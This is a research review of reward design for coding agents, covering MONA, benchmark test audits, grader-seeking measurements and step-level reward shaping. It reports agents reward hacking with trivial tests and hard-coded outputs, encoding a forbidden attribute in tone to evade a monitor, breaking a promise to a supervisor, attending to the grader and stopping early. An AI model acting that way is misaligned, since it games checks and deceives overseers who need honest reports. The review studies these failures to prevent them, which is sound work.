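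David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said in an interview that some people once used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). The term now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimizing their sum, and the safety argument for MONA doesn't carry over to that kind of training.

### A coding agent that writes its own tests

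Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the agent writes tests that are then used to grade its own code. They built a set of 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem. A judge model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected output correct, but was not told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. In the second step, the agent wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the solution passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

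The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model already good at such problems. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which they believe subtly affected its learning. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using identical rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the solution also influenced how the agent learned to write the tests.

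Some hypothetical scores show why this matters. The experiment gave the test-writing score a tenth of the weight of the solution score. Suppose the judge gives varied tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's code passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Without the length penalty, the two methods would compare these totals when training the test-writing step:

| Tests | Weighted test score | Solution score | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
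|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

The judge scores the trivial tests lower than the varied ones, although it has not recognized the trivial tests as part of a hack. Ordinary training still favours the trivial tests, whereas MONA favours the varied ones.

The real agents behaved much like this. After 300 to 400 training steps, both wrote better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent included whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary agent was openly reward hacking. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a "solution" that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The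 ordinary agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent did better on held-out tests that neither agent had written.

Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since they were correct and should have earned full marks. Lindner answered that the judge probably gave somewhat higher scores to fuller sets of tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Both agents had the same judge, so this bias cannot explain the difference between them, but it may have been necessary for MONA's good result. If trivial and fuller tests had scored the same, MONA would have removed the incentive to write trivial tests without giving the agent a reason to avoid them.

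MONA also left a simpler hack available. In the second step, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognized each test input and returned the expected output. The penalty for long code limited this. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such single-step hacks are easier to detect because the overseer has only one action to examine. That is plausible for a short function, but less so for a turn that changes thousands of lines.

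### When outcomes leak into approval

A second experiment tested the source of the approval directly. The agent summarized invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one based only on its own summary. By design, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor model penalized any hint of nationality in the summary.

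The ordinary agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor detected almost nothing. The agent had learned to describe applicants of one nationality in a more negative tone. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality. The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone.

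The researchers then kept MONA's short-sighted training but changed the approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result became the summary's score. The hidden signal returned, because a slanted summary led the frozen model to the rewarded answer. This is essentially the method of letting a reference policy finish the task. Its accuracy makes it attractive for credit assignment, but here that accuracy removed the safety benefit.

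In a blog post about the work, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accordingly exclude step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes". The paper ranks six ways of constructing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues.
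3. A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation, and the result becomes the score.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main experiments used the second construction, and the frozen loan model illustrates the fourth. The team argued for the rest of the ranking but left it for others to test. As a practical compromise, one of the researchers recommended in the discussion below the post by Farquhar and colleagues that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to prevent simple mistakes.

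Outcomes can also affect approval through the overseer's reasoning. Filan described an overseer who correctly foresees a high score but not the bad means of reaching it. For example, a coding agent might propose a script that keeps rewriting the program until all the tests pass. An overseer who approves the script because it should make the tests pass has reintroduced the flawed measure. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and had no general solution.

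### The cost of limited foresight

A MONA agent's planning is limited by its overseer's foresight. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, initially looked like a blunder but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because a human overseer would not have seen its value.

The agent can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the overseer scores each action by the reward it would expect to earn if it took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action earns at least as much as the overseer would alone. The agent can earn more by finding actions that the overseer would not have thought of but can recognize as good.

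Byrnes expected process-level supervision to reduce performance far more in very capable systems. An auditor who looks at one step lacks the context the agent has built up over the project. In Byrnes's example, an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier how it tempers its steel bolts. To see that this question is worth more than a thousand similar ones, the auditor might have to redo much of the design work. Steps that gather information, which are common in coding sessions, are especially hard to judge because the auditor can't tell what the agent already knows. However, Byrnes based this forecast on a particular view of how future AI will work, and allowed that supervision might not reduce the performance of 2023 systems, or might even improve it.

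Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for agents whose hacks people can no longer detect. For the systems of early 2025, they recommended better monitoring instead. They also warned against using a monitor's verdicts as an ordinary training reward, because an agent can learn to evade the monitor.

It remains unclear how much realistic coding agents would lose under process-level supervision. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that his team had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but had not managed to. The coding experiment had only two steps, and nobody would build a coding agent that way.

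*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up on the original MONA team's simplest test, a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking a camera with another box. In the original team's published data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. The MONA agent's approval came from a perfect overseer, which the researchers could compute because they knew the intended behaviour.

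Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two small learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence of safety. Heath also trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. The model that predicts hacking also needs examples of it, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because its overseer doesn't need to recognize the hack.

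The safety claims that a step score can support therefore depend on both its source and the way training uses it:

| Safety claim | Outcome-derived score | Approval-based score, with later rewards passed back | Approval-based score, with each step trained alone (MONA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training discourages a step that the overseer recognizes as harmful | Only if the step lowers the expected final score | Only if later rewards do not outweigh the disapproval | Yes, unless its immediate reward outweighs the disapproval |
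| Training does not reward early steps for setting up a later hack | No | No | Yes, if outcomes do not leak into the approval |
| Training discourages a hack within one step | Only if the outcome measure penalizes it | Only if the overseer detects it and other rewards do not outweigh the disapproval | Only if the overseer detects it and the immediate reward does not outweigh the disapproval |
| The agent has no harmful goals of its own | No | No | No |

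## Measurements of what tests and merges miss

The less people can trust the final verdict on a session, the stronger the case for judging its steps. Verdicts can be wrong, missing or late, and each problem needs a different remedy. If a verdict is wrong, such as a pass for a faulty repair, the grader needs to be better. Many sessions have no verdict because they produce nothing that is tested or reviewed by a maintainer, so an overseer needs a substitute. When a verdict arrives months later, an earlier sign of quality can be more useful even if it is less accurate.

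### Tests compared with human review

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 is an early comparison of tests with human review of the same work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

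Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the developers' tests, and none of the four was finished work. One had a fault in its core logic, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Submissions that failed the developers' tests had the same testing and documentation faults at similar rates, so passing was little evidence of quality beyond the core logic. The reviewers estimated that a passing submission still needed 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time the whole task had taken a person. Four submissions are too few to establish a rate, and both projects have unusually high standards.

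METR repeated the comparison with real maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts had screened for fairness. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reported each model's acceptance rate as a share of that baseline, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

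After this adjustment, the models' scores under maintainer review were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had only stylistic faults, but others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. Human contributors normally revise their work after feedback, but the agents had no chance to, so the gap doesn't show a fixed limit on their ability. The newest model tested dated from September 2025, and current models may do better.

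The 68% baseline also shows that merge decisions are a noisy outcome signal, since maintainers rejected about a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted. Training that rewarded only merges would sometimes penalize work that was good enough to merge.

### Faulty patches that pass

SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the original human patch changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that those files may not cover everything a new patch could break. In that paper's audit, the researchers ran all the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed, and 68 failed, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies.

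The audit also compared how each patch and the human solution behaved on newly generated inputs, and found suspicious differences in 260 patches. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A bug report often doesn't specify what should happen in an unusual case, so more tests would not always show whether a patch is correct.

Sometimes the tests run but the grading software records the wrong result. Wu and colleagues describe another audit, UTBoost, in which correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

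The largest of these audits is *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. The model then produced deliberately faulty patches that passed every test so far, and wrote further tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The first-place agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth.

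One task required a program to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without doing the conversion. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

Stricter tests can introduce their own errors. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests required details specific to the human solution. They revised or removed those tests before reporting the main result. Excluding those 53 tasks would reduce the rejections to 1,683, or 15%. Wu and colleagues add that the count still depends on the new tests' assumptions about correct behaviour. The exact rate of false passes is therefore uncertain, although the audits leave little doubt that they are common.

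In training, GRPO would reward a false pass exactly like a real one, and better credit assignment would not correct the error.

AI-generated tests have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 tasks in which the tool Agentless produced the initial patches and another tool, e-Otter++, produced the tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated tests (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. After the model revised its patches using the generated test results, more patches passed the generated tests, but the share of these passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5%.

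### Correct patches that fail

Tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test suite imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.

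These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked tasks on which its model struggled, but they imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, were flawed. The METR study had seemed more reassuring, because its maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 tasks. The two results are compatible, as a patch that fails an unfair test may also be bad for other reasons.

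In training, a model would usually learn nothing from a test that requires a name no one could guess, because every session would fail. But a model that has memorized the original code can still pass, and training would then reward memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning recalled release notes that mentioned the required parameter. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

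OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the advice after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while engineers in a separate review classed 34.1% as broken. The flaws included tests that were too strict and tests so weak that they let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

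SWE-Bench Pro's harder tasks did not come with better tests. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 of the tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Reviewers could detect such copying from an agent's trajectory, but not from a pass-or-fail verdict.

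### Sessions without a verdict

Ordinary use, unlike a benchmark, does not provide a verdict on every session. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In 25% of the sessions, people wrote all the code that entered the project, while the agent did other work such as explaining code or finding bugs. Those sessions therefore had no agent-written change to test or merge.

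About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. The share rose to 65% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, but Baumann and colleagues could not tell whether that code was better or users had checked it less carefully. The conversations were more informative, showing that users interrupted the agent, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about half of their exchanges with it.

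Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tried to turn such behaviour into a usable signal. They divided 38,241 conversations with coding agents into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. Only 6% of the segments had a label showing whether a maintainer had merged the resulting change. Only 4% had a label for code survival, defined as

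$$\text{survival}=\frac{\text{lines from the segment in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the segment added or modified}}$$

Both labels only approximate success. A merge label applies to every segment that contributed to the change, even if later work overwrote most of its code. Survival assigns credit more precisely, but the researchers could calculate it only when the logs clearly linked a segment to particular edits. It also covers only the period up to the merge, so it cannot show whether the code worked well afterwards.

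To use the unlabelled segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features called Critic Rubrics. Language models proposed patterns that distinguished successful sessions from unsuccessful ones, and experts merged and refined them. Thirteen features describe the agent's faults, such as misunderstanding the user, skipping reasonable tests or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's reply, including its overall sentiment and whether the user asks the agent to undo work. Two record technical failures, separating those the agent caused from those outside its control. OpenAI's o3 labelled the features from the trajectory and any user reply, with no information about whether the change had been merged or survived.

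These features predicted test results much better than real-world outcomes. On benchmarks, success rates were 14 to 21 percentage points lower when agents skipped tests, debugged too little or left the work incomplete. In real use, skipping tests made almost no difference to the outcome labels, but success rates were 13 points lower when users asked the agent to undo work.

Segments in which the agent took risky actions without permission had a success rate 5 points higher than the rest. This suggests that surviving code and merges, like the tests in the bug repair, can't be relied on to penalize a dangerous step. The risky actions didn't necessarily help, since they may be more common in certain kinds of task.

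Wang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the features of every segment, and success where a label existed. They call it a critic, but it scores finished segments, unlike the critics used for turn-level credit, which score unfinished sessions. They tested it on real segments and on 148 SWE-bench tasks, each with eight attempts that included both passes and failures. The critic chose one attempt per task.

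| How the critic was trained | Ranking accuracy on real segments (AUC) | Chosen attempts that passed on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| No critic (random choice) | 0.50 | 57.9% |
| Benchmark sessions only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Real use added, with survival labels | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Real use added, with survival labels and the 24 features | 0.69 | 73.8% |

AUC is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.69 is better than chance but far too low to decide whether an individual session went well. The benchmark result is stronger, but the gain of 15.9 points covers only tasks where the choice of attempt mattered. Averaged over all 500 tasks, the gain is about 4.7 points. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 worked about as well as choosing among eight, and needed only 1.35 attempts on average.

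The features didn't help every version. With merges as the measure of success, adding them lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. The critic also helped little in selecting training examples. Training a model on segments the critic chose raised its SWE-bench score from 46.6% to 47.8%, a difference of six tasks. Training instead on segments whose code had fully survived raised it to 50.4%. Observed outcomes were therefore more useful than the critic's predictions, but existed for only a small fraction of the sessions.

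### Verdicts that arrive late

Maintainers tend to take longer to reject an agent's change than to merge it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes in which agents tried to make programs run faster. The median time was 1.2 hours for merges and 24.3 hours for rejections. About a quarter of the rejections took more than a week. More than a third came within a day but without an explanation from a person, so they didn't show what was wrong. Some delays didn't reflect human judgement, because Devin, an autonomous coding agent, closes many of its own inactive proposals.

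Faults that appear after a merge take even longer to detect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged changes for 90 days. Maintainers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people, and changes by Devin about 1.3 times as often. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the rate for people. These figures can help a company choose an agent, but they come too late to correct a session.

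Later fixes also provide little information about each change. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a study in which only 3.68% of agents' merged changes received a follow-up fix within 30 days. By the formula for $b(p)$, learning whether a change received such a fix provides about 0.23 bits per change, after a month's wait. A change that received no fix may still contain a fault that nobody has noticed yet.

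The ambiguity remains even when researchers track code for longer after it is merged. Studies have tracked merged code for periods from three days to more than five months, and have reached conflicting conclusions about how long it lasts. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how far such conclusions depend on the method by analysing 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged changes in many ways. In 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects, Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. Once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, this was true in only three.

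Results were more stable for agents under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their code tended to last longer than human code under most methods. But developers also change good code when their needs change and leave bad code alone when nobody uses it, so survival after a merge is a late and noisy signal of quality.

### Agents that attend to the grader

Training on verdicts can also teach an agent about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can learn a cheating trick without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well while it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

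Observation alone cannot separate reward-seeking from a real wish to follow the developer's intentions when both lead to the same action. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies on invented news articles, papers and similar documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred a feature $f$, such as a certain coding style, while the developer preferred its opposite. The other learned the reverse. Reward-seeking appears as the gap

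$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's work has the feature. A gap near zero means that neither authority has more influence than the other, and a positive gap means that the model favours the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. The growth therefore seems specific to the grader, although its strength varied between evaluations.

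In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then received a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Neither version had the safety training that a released model receives, and the experiment planted the beliefs about the grader. The results show how strongly such beliefs can affect a model's behavior, but they don't measure how often models break promises in ordinary sessions.

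The summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of that model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training sessions. Awareness alone doesn't mean the model acted to please the grader.

A correct repair passes whether the agent was trying to help the user or to satisfy the grader, so the outcome signal does not show reward-seeking in these cases. More accurate tests would not reveal it either. Step scores may also miss it, because the agent could learn to satisfy whoever scores the steps.

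Agents that attend to the grader may also stop work too soon. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes agents that guess which tests a grader will run, write a few easy checks and declare the task finished when those pass. They don't alter the grader or hard-code the answers, so a monitor looking for familiar forms of cheating may find nothing. If the real grader is equally shallow, it wrongly passes the work, because important cases remain untested. Fu's account is based on practical experience and gives no rates. Fu reports that forcing the agent to keep working or training it on better examples improved the results considerably, but the cause remained unclear.

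## Training experiments: progress measured by running the code

A test suite gives a separate result for each test, but GRPO uses only whether all of them passed. Suppose that in the bug repair, the agent gets two of the four failing tests to pass at turn 41. The harness could detect this progress at once by rerunning the 204 tests. Several research groups have turned such measurements into step-level rewards for coding agents. These rewards require no human labels and no model to judge the turns.

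The share of tests that pass is a poor reward for repair tasks. When 200 of 204 tests pass before the agent does anything, it starts with 98% of the maximum reward, and the whole repair is worth only the remaining 2%. An edit that makes four failing tests pass and breaks four others leaves the reward unchanged. *CodeLift* (2026) describes two further problems. Some suites check one behaviour with many near-identical tests and another with a single test, so the first counts for far more. A patch can also score well by passing all the trivial tests while failing every difficult one. CodeLift's training method rebalances the tests, and it produced better agents than either a pass-or-fail reward or the pass rate.

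The timing of the reward also matters. An agent rewarded with the pass rate after every turn could increase its total reward by taking more turns. If it were rewarded for each newly passing test and not penalized for newly failing ones, it could keep breaking and fixing the same test for as long as the session lasted.

### Paying for changes in a potential

Researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem that solved it, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

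Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Their method starts with a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that measures how much progress the agent has made when it is in state $s$. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the change in potential:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When later rewards count in full ($\gamma = 1$), riding away from the goal loses exactly as much reward as riding towards it gains, so a full circle gains nothing overall.

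Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse policy come out best unless the task has some special structure. (Multiplying all the original rewards by a positive constant is harmless too.)

The guarantee needs care when sessions end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the rewards over a session of $N$ turns. If $U$ is the original total, the new total is

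$$U_\Phi=U+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't influence the agent's choices. But the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the session ends, which the agent partly controls. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two end states, one with a real reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a real reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, it receives 1,000 for the worthless state and 110 for the useful one.

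Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a session ends, which cancels the shaping reward the agent has collected along the way. Under this condition, *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for systems that control language-model agents over a fixed number of steps. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential is inaccurate. A bad measure of progress may slow the agent's learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

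### How SWE-MILE scores a turn

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents using two potentials. One measures how many of the relevant files the agent has found, and the other the state of the tests.

The relevant files come from annotations in the training data or from the reference solution, the change that human developers actually made. Each relevant file $f$ has an exposure $q_f$. It is 0 at first, 0.2 once the file's path has appeared in search results, and 1 once the agent has seen the file's contents. The navigation potential is the average exposure over the set $\mathcal H$ of relevant files:

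$$q_{f,t}=\max\left(q_{f,t-1},\,q^{\text{observed}}_{f,t}\right)\qquad\qquad \Phi^{\text{navi}}_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal H}q_{f,t}$$

Because exposure never falls, rereading a file earns nothing. A failed read also earns nothing, because the harness checks the output the agent received as well as the command it wrote.

For the tests, let $p_t$ be the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, and $b_t$ the share of the originally passing tests that now fail. The verification potential is

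$$\Phi^{\text{veri}}_t=p_t-0.1\cdot\mathbf 1[b_t>0]-0.5\,b_t$$

where $\mathbf 1[b_t>0]$ is 1 if the agent has broken any test and 0 otherwise. This fixed penalty of 0.1 keeps a single broken test among 200 from being negligible. The reward for a turn is the change in a weighted sum:

$$\Phi_t=0.05\,\Phi^{\text{navi}}_t+0.2\,\Phi^{\text{veri}}_t\qquad\qquad r_t=\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$$

In the bug repair, suppose the agent has already read both relevant files and then makes three edits:

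| Edit | Failing tests fixed (of 4) | Other tests broken (of 200) | Verification potential | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Fixes half the bug | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fixes the rest but breaks one test | 4 | 1 | 0.8975 | 0.0795 |
| Repairs the breakage | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.0205 |

The rewards add up to 0.2, the same as for one edit that fixed everything cleanly. If the agent broke and repaired the test again, it would lose 0.0205 and then regain it.

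The weights strongly favour fixing failing tests over keeping the others passing, though. An edit that fixed all four tests and broke 100 of the other 200 would have a potential of 0.65 and earn 0.13. The session would still be a failure in the final verdict if the agent left the code in that state.

A successful edit usually depends on earlier searching and reading, so SWE-MILE passes some of its reward back to the turns before it. The full process credit for turn $t$ is

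$$C_t=r_t+0.2\sum_{u>t}0.9^{\,u-t}\,r_u-0.25\,m_t$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the agent's tool call was malformed and 0 otherwise. If an edit at turn 41 earns 0.1, turn 40 gets 0.018 of backward credit and turn 31 gets about 0.007. The formula cannot tell a useful search from an irrelevant one, so a pointless detour just before a good edit gets the same backward credit as the search that made the edit possible.

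The training program then adds the process credit to an outcome advantage, which is the session's own reward minus the average reward of the other sessions on the same task (a leave-one-out method called RLOO). If 2 of 16 sessions pass, each passing session has an outcome advantage of about +0.93 and each failing one about −0.13. In a failing session, a turn that fixes two tests has a combined advantage of −0.03 before any backward credit, and a turn that fixes all four has +0.07. Training can therefore reinforce a good edit even if the agent later undoes it.

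SWE-MILE adds information about the turns where something measurable changed, but every turn still shares the outcome advantage, so routine turns continue to add noise under GRPO.

### Where the theorem's guarantee ends

Cui and colleagues say that the 1999 theorem inspired their rewards. A plain difference in potential is also the right form for a pass-or-fail reward without discounting. But the complete method departs from the theorem in several ways, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

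SWE-MILE does not set the final potential to zero. A failing session keeps its reward for partial progress, so training can prefer a strategy that passes less often. Suppose one strategy passes 50% of the time and otherwise fixes nothing, while another passes 45% of the time and otherwise fixes three of the four tests. With a reward of 1 for passing plus the verification rewards, their average totals are

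$$0.5\times1.2=0.60\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.45\times1.2+0.55\times0.15\approx0.62$$

The second strategy earns more reward, although the first passes more often. The reward for finding files has a similar effect, because it amounts to a one-time bonus for each file. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such a bonus prevents repeated collection but can still change which sessions training reinforces.

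Backward credit departs from the theorem in another way. The theorem applies when the agent maximizes the sum of all rewards, so every action is judged by everything that follows it, but SWE-MILE passes back at most 18% of a later reward. Suppose a good redesign has to break 100 of the 200 working tests at one turn and restores them five turns later. Under the theorem, the loss and the later gain would cancel, and the redesign would be judged only by its result. Under SWE-MILE, the turn that breaks the tests loses 0.07 and gets back only 0.008, which discourages the redesign. The same rule gives extra protection against an agent that breaks code in order to fix it, since the turn that breaks the code always loses more than it gets back.

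The penalty for malformed tool calls is meant to change the agent's behaviour and isn't a change in any potential. It also applies when the agent tries to edit the protected tests or rewrite the repository's version history. The harness blocks and undoes both.

Setting the final potential to zero would restore part of the guarantee, but the turn that submits the work would then lose up to 0.25. Because SWE-MILE credits each turn mostly for its immediate effect, the agent might learn to put off submitting. The outcome advantage is usually larger than any of these distortions, so they may do little harm in practice, but this would need to be tested because the theorem doesn't settle it.

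### Running the tests in a copy

Computing the verification potential requires a full test run after every edit, and waiting for each run would make the agent much slower. Cui and colleagues therefore start each session with two identical sandboxes, isolated environments that each hold a copy of the repository, and the agent works in one of them. After every action, the harness compares a fingerprint of the files with the previous one. If anything has changed, it sends the action to the second, "shadow" sandbox, which repeats the changes in order and runs the tests after each one. The model writes its next action while the tests run.

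Across 9,600 training sessions, agents averaged about 47 turns, and the shadow sandbox ran the tests about four times per session. Repeating an action and running the tests took about nine seconds, but the training program waited only about two seconds at the end of a session. Text generation alone took more than five minutes per session. The tests ran on CPUs that are mostly idle while the GPUs train the model.

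The method works only if repeating the same actions produces the same state. That is usually true of a repository in a sandbox, but a website can change between visits. Even in a sandbox, the copy could differ from the original if the agent changed something outside the repository, such as an installed package, because the shadow sandbox repeats only the actions that changed the repository's files.

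### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Other methods try to find useful turns without measuring progress. They look for moments when several sessions were in the same situation and compare what happened next.

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced one called GiGPO. The training program runs several sessions on a task, as in GRPO, and then collects all the actions that agents took from identical states. It values each action by the session's final reward, discounted by the number of turns still to come:

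$$R_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R\qquad\qquad A^S_t=\frac{R_t-\mathrm{mean}(R\text{ in the same state})}{\mathrm{std}(R\text{ in the same state})}$$

The program adds this step-level advantage $A^S_t$ to the ordinary session-level one. In an online shop, for example, one agent might choose the wrong item on a results page, go back and choose the right one, while another agent moves to the next page and never finds it. Of the three choices made on that first results page, the right item ranks first because success followed soonest, the wrong item ranks second, and moving on ranks last.

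This works well when situations recur. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, more than 65% of states recurred. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO reached 90.8% success there, compared with 77.6% for GRPO. Finding the matches and computing the extra advantages took about half a second in a training iteration of roughly six minutes. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that a later method called RTMC, which arranges sessions in a tree, computes essentially the same advantages as GiGPO.

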